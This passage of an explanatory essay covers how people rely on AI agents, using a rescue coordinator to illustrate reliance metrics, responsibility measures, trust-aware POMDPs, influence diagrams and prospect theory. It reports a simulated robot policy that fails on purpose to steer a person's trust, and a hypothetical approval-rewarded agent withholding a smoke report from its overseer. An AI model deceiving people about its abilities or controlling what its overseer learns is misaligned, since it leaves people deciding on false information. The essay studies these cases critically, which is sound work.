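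Guo and colleagues express these losses in two formulas. *R* is the ideal user's score (84), *R*₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better (80), and *B* is the person's actual score. *R*ᵐ is the best score an ideal user could get at the person's reliance level, which is 84 for the coordinator and 80 for her colleague.

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/(*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀)

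The coordinator has a discrimination loss of 1.5 and no reliance loss, while her colleague has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. Telling the coordinator to raise or lower her trust in the agent would not help, because what she needs to know is that smoke makes the agent unreliable.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They found that people fell short of an ideal user mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people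 that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from human judgements, so the team could hardly have outperformed the AI however its advice was displayed.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its direction. Every hotel review is different, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right about a particular review. The main calculation assumes the ideal user knew the observed results in advance. In the rescue example, such a user would get all 30 disagreements right and score 90 instead of 84, which makes the coordinator look worse than she is. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this hindsight, and reached the same conclusions.

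### The human share of a decision

A coordinator who signs every order may still have little influence over what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that influence. For a person who decides after seeing a machine's report, the measure is

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the person's choices, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about them. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's report. The coordinator's responsibility is zero if she always does what the agent recommends, because no uncertainty then remains, and 1 if the agent's report doesn't help predict her choices.

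Suppose she enters all 74 sectors without a warning and 13 of the 26 with one. Her choices have an entropy of 0.56 bits. Of this, 0.26 bits remain once the agent's report is known, so her responsibility is 47 per cent.

In theory, an ideal user's share falls as the machine gets better and rises as the person gets better. Douer and Meyer tested this with 60 students in a simulated factory. The students judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, and a red or green signal showed them the machine's classification. The researchers varied the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and independently varied the machine's by making its signal correct for either 69 or 87 per cent of items.

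| Student's *d*′ | Machine's *d*′ | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The students were close to the ideal except when they were poor judges with a good machine, in which case they took almost four times the share they should have. Together with the machine they reached a *d*′ of 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal. They moved their threshold between red and green only about half as far as an ideal user would, which suggests they gave the machine too little weight.

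Douer and Meyer rightly conclude that putting a person "into the loop" does not guarantee a meaningful human contribution. A high score doesn't guarantee one either, because the measure shows how much a person's choices vary independently of the agent, not whether that variation does any good. A coordinator who tossed a coin for every sector with a warning would also score about 47 per cent, although she had added no knowledge. If she instead overruled the agent once in 1,000 sectors, and saved a crew by doing so, she would score about 1 per cent.

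The model also leaves out time. In it, a person who has to approve each action and a person who can only veto it have the same responsibility if they make the same choices, even if the veto comes too late.

### Trust as a hidden state

So far each sector has been a separate decision. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes someone who acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action changes one state into another, the possible observations, and the rewards. The decision-maker gives each state a probability, updates it after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including the value of what the action may reveal.

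The standard example has the same payoffs as the coordinator's decision. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and each listen loses 1. When the player listens, the growl seems to come from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After one growl, opening the other door would still lose 6.5 points on average. After two growls from the same side, it would gain 6.7. Listening is therefore worthwhile even though one growl is not enough to act on. Similarly, if a model treats the agent's miss rate as a hidden state, the value of an inspection includes what it reveals about the agent, which the calculation for a single sector leaves out.

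*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats a person's trust as the hidden state in a model for a robot that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if it drops the glass, and loses none if it drops a bottle.

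In the model, trust is a number from 1 to 7 that tends to rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails. Trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with each object. Expected points then set the probability that she lets it try, so her choice can vary even when the expected points are the same. With the glass, she lets the robot try about 86 per cent of the time if she thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success, but only about 14 per cent of the time if she thinks it has a 60 per cent chance.

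Chen and colleagues fitted the model to answers from 222 people who had watched videos of the robot. It predicted their choices slightly better than a version in which beliefs about the robot stayed fixed (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). This improvement is weak evidence for the role of trust, because the trust model has at least three more coefficients and the improvement is too small to be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

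The experiments that followed are more persuasive. A robot that used the trust model cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last, while another that ignored trust went for the glass at once. In tests with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, teams scored significantly more points with the first robot. People stopped it from taking the glass 31 per cent less often online and 71 per cent less often in the laboratory. Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The study therefore shows that the order helped, but not that a single trust score fully explains why.

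The robot never failed in those experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. The best policy began with the can, to find out how far the person trusted the robot. If she let it continue, the robot dropped bottles on purpose so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. More trust is therefore not always better, but the deliberate failures also misled the person about how well the robot handled bottles. The robot could not speak, whereas an agent that can write could lower her trust about glasses more honestly by telling her that it usually drops them.

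The model needs that trick partly because it represents trust as a single number, whereas a person can trust a robot with bottles but not with glass. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a model in which the person and the robot adjust their beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities. In the paper's experiments, this adjustment improved team performance and people's trust.

### When each member models the other

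An ordinary POMDP treats other people's actions as random noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) replaces this noise with a model of the other person. In its interactive POMDPs, the hidden state includes that person's beliefs, preferences and way of choosing.

For example, when the agent drops sector 7 from the plan, it could estimate a 70 per cent chance that the coordinator has read the notice. Interrupting her loses 1 point, and leaving her with a false belief loses 20. Interrupting avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, so the agent should interrupt her. It should stay quiet only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that she knows. A model without probabilities could represent the agent's belief that she had read the notice, but not how sure the agent must be to stay quiet.

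The human teammate can model the agent too. If she knows that it interrupts her about every important change, she can infer from its silence that the plan probably still stands. The agent may then have to account for her inference, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that when beliefs can nest without limit, a finite calculation can get closer and closer to the best plan but is not guaranteed to find it. In practice, designers model only a few layers of beliefs.

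Even then, the calculation takes a lot of computation. The tiger game has three actions and two possible sounds, which gives 2,187 different plans for three steps and more than 14 million for four. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the full range of nested beliefs with a random sample. This makes beliefs easier to update but does not address the rapid growth in the number of plans.

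### The decision as a diagram

An influence diagram maps what a decision depends on, using nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the person knows when she makes it, as *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) explains. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended these diagrams to several decision-makers with different payoffs. Solving one of their diagrams means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that such a diagram is often much smaller than a tree of every possible sequence of moves, especially when the players have incomplete information.

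Different payoffs matter when an AI agent's training rewards it for something other than the coordinator's goal. Suppose the agent is rewarded whenever she approves a plan, and it also decides whether to tell her that smoke hid half the photographs. The diagram has an arrow from the agent's decision to what she knows, and another from her approval to the agent's reward. The 2012 paper calls control over another player's information "revealing-denying". A designer who finds this pattern has a reason to take the smoke report out of the agent's control before anyone uses the system.

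For questions about risk, a looser sketch of the coordinator's choice is more useful:

AI report → belief about the hazard → choice

blame → payoffs as she feels them → choice

Each arrow represents a claim about cause and effect, which an experimenter can test by changing the variable at the arrow's start while holding everything else constant.

| Arrow | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | What she measures |
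|---|---|---|---|
| Report → belief | the warning, or the miss rate given for the agent | the photograph of the sector | the chance of a hazard that people state |
| Belief → choice | the chance of a hazard, which she tells people outright | points and blame | whether they enter |
| Payoffs → choice | the points lost in a hazardous sector | the stated chance and blame | the highest chance at which they enter |
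| Blame → payoffs | who has to answer for a loss | the stated chance and the points | how bad people say the loss would be for them, and whether they enter |

She should measure belief and choice separately. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, no fixed rule linked people's probability estimates to their yes-or-no answers. The sketch may also need an arrow directly from the report to choice. If everyone knows and believes that a sector has a 5 per cent chance of a hazard, a green "safe" label adds no information. If people still enter more often with the label, the report affects their choice without changing their belief. That would be good evidence of automation bias in the narrow sense of obeying the machine.

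Data from ordinary work can't replace these experiments. A coordinator probably inspects the sectors that worry her most, so inspected sectors may have more accidents than the others even if inspections prevent many. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed causal games to handle causal questions when several decision-makers respond to one another. A causal game separates a prediction (how many accidents happen in sectors she inspects) from an intervention (how many would happen if a rule made her inspect every sector) and a counterfactual (whether an inspection would have protected the crew that was hurt on Tuesday).

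Their "mechanised" version adds a node for each player's decision rule, with arrows from whatever the rule depends on. This suits the inspection problem, where the coordinator changes her rule and stops inspecting if the supplier announces that the agent has improved, but keeps the same rule if the agent gets worse without an announcement. An analyst who assumes that she always adapts will underestimate the harm of the unannounced decline, and one who assumes that she never adapts will overestimate the benefit of the announced improvement.

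*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) also allows for uncertainty about the arrows themselves. This fits most organisations better, since they don't know whether blame affects their staff's decisions.

### How people weigh losses and small chances

Drawing an arrow from payoffs to choice assumes that people turn points and probabilities into a decision in some regular way. The best-known account of this is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, become less sensitive as amounts grow, and give small probabilities too much weight. With typical values from the 1992 version, a gain of *x* is worth *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* is worth −2.25*x*^0.88. A 1 per cent chance of a loss is weighted as if it were about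 4 per cent.

Someone who maximised expected points would enter any sector whose chance of a hazard was below 9.1 per cent. Adding the stronger feeling for losses lowers this limit to 4.3 per cent. Adding the reduced sensitivity to large amounts raises it to 5.5 per cent, because a loss of 100 then feels less than ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Adding the extra weight on small chances lowers it to about 1.5 per cent. This coordinator would stay out of sectors with a 2.7 per cent chance of a hazard, even though she knew the odds and would gain points on average by entering.

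An experimenter who knew only her 1.5 per cent limit could not tell which of these tendencies caused it. Varying the stakes at fixed odds helps to identify how she feels about gains and losses, and varying the odds at fixed stakes shows how she weighs probabilities. This takes many choices per person. It also works only if she believes the stated odds, because overweighting a 1 per cent chance looks the same as thinking the chance is 4 per cent.

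Prospect theory suggests that an AI could change how much risk people take without changing their underlying attitudes to risk, by changing the reference point against which they judge outcomes. Suppose the coordinator can either rescue 15 people for certain or take an even chance of rescuing 10 or 20. If her reference point is 10, both options look like gains, and the theory predicts that she will take the certain 15. If the agent's morning plan forecast 20 rescues and she adopts that as her reference point, both options look like shortfalls, and the theory predicts that she will gamble. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same options but different morning forecasts. Anyone who saw only the choices might conclude that the higher forecast had changed people's attitudes to risk, when it had only changed their reference point.

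### Unknown odds and changing agents

The inspection calculation assumed that 20 per cent of sectors are hazardous, but nobody knows the true share on the first day after an earthquake. If it were 5 per cent, an inspection with the agent that misses 10 per cent of hazards would save 0.58 points instead of 2.7 and would no longer be worth the 1 point it takes. The best threshold for warnings would change too. An organisation should therefore work out its rules for several plausible shares and check whether they change before relying on any one set.

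People also reason less thoroughly than the models assume. Rescue workers don't calculate thousands of plans or three layers of beliefs. A model of an ideal user is still a useful benchmark, but a designer who uses it to predict real behaviour may be badly wrong. Douer and Meyer's students, for example, kept overruling the better machine. Chen's model allows for inconsistent choices, which is more realistic, but this makes different explanations harder to tell apart because researchers can attribute the failures of each to chance.

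Agents that change are a harder problem. Douer and Meyer assume a system whose behaviour stays the same over time, and Chen and colleagues assume a robot with fixed abilities. But a software agent may get a new version every few weeks. Even if the coordinator spent ten shifts inspecting every sector that had no warning, she would expect to find only 0.8 misses from an agent with a miss rate of 1 per cent and 2.9 from one at the break-even rate of 3.6 per cent. If she treated two or more misses as a sign of the worse agent, she would be wrong about one time in five with either agent. By the time she had enough data to be confident, the supplier might have replaced the agent.
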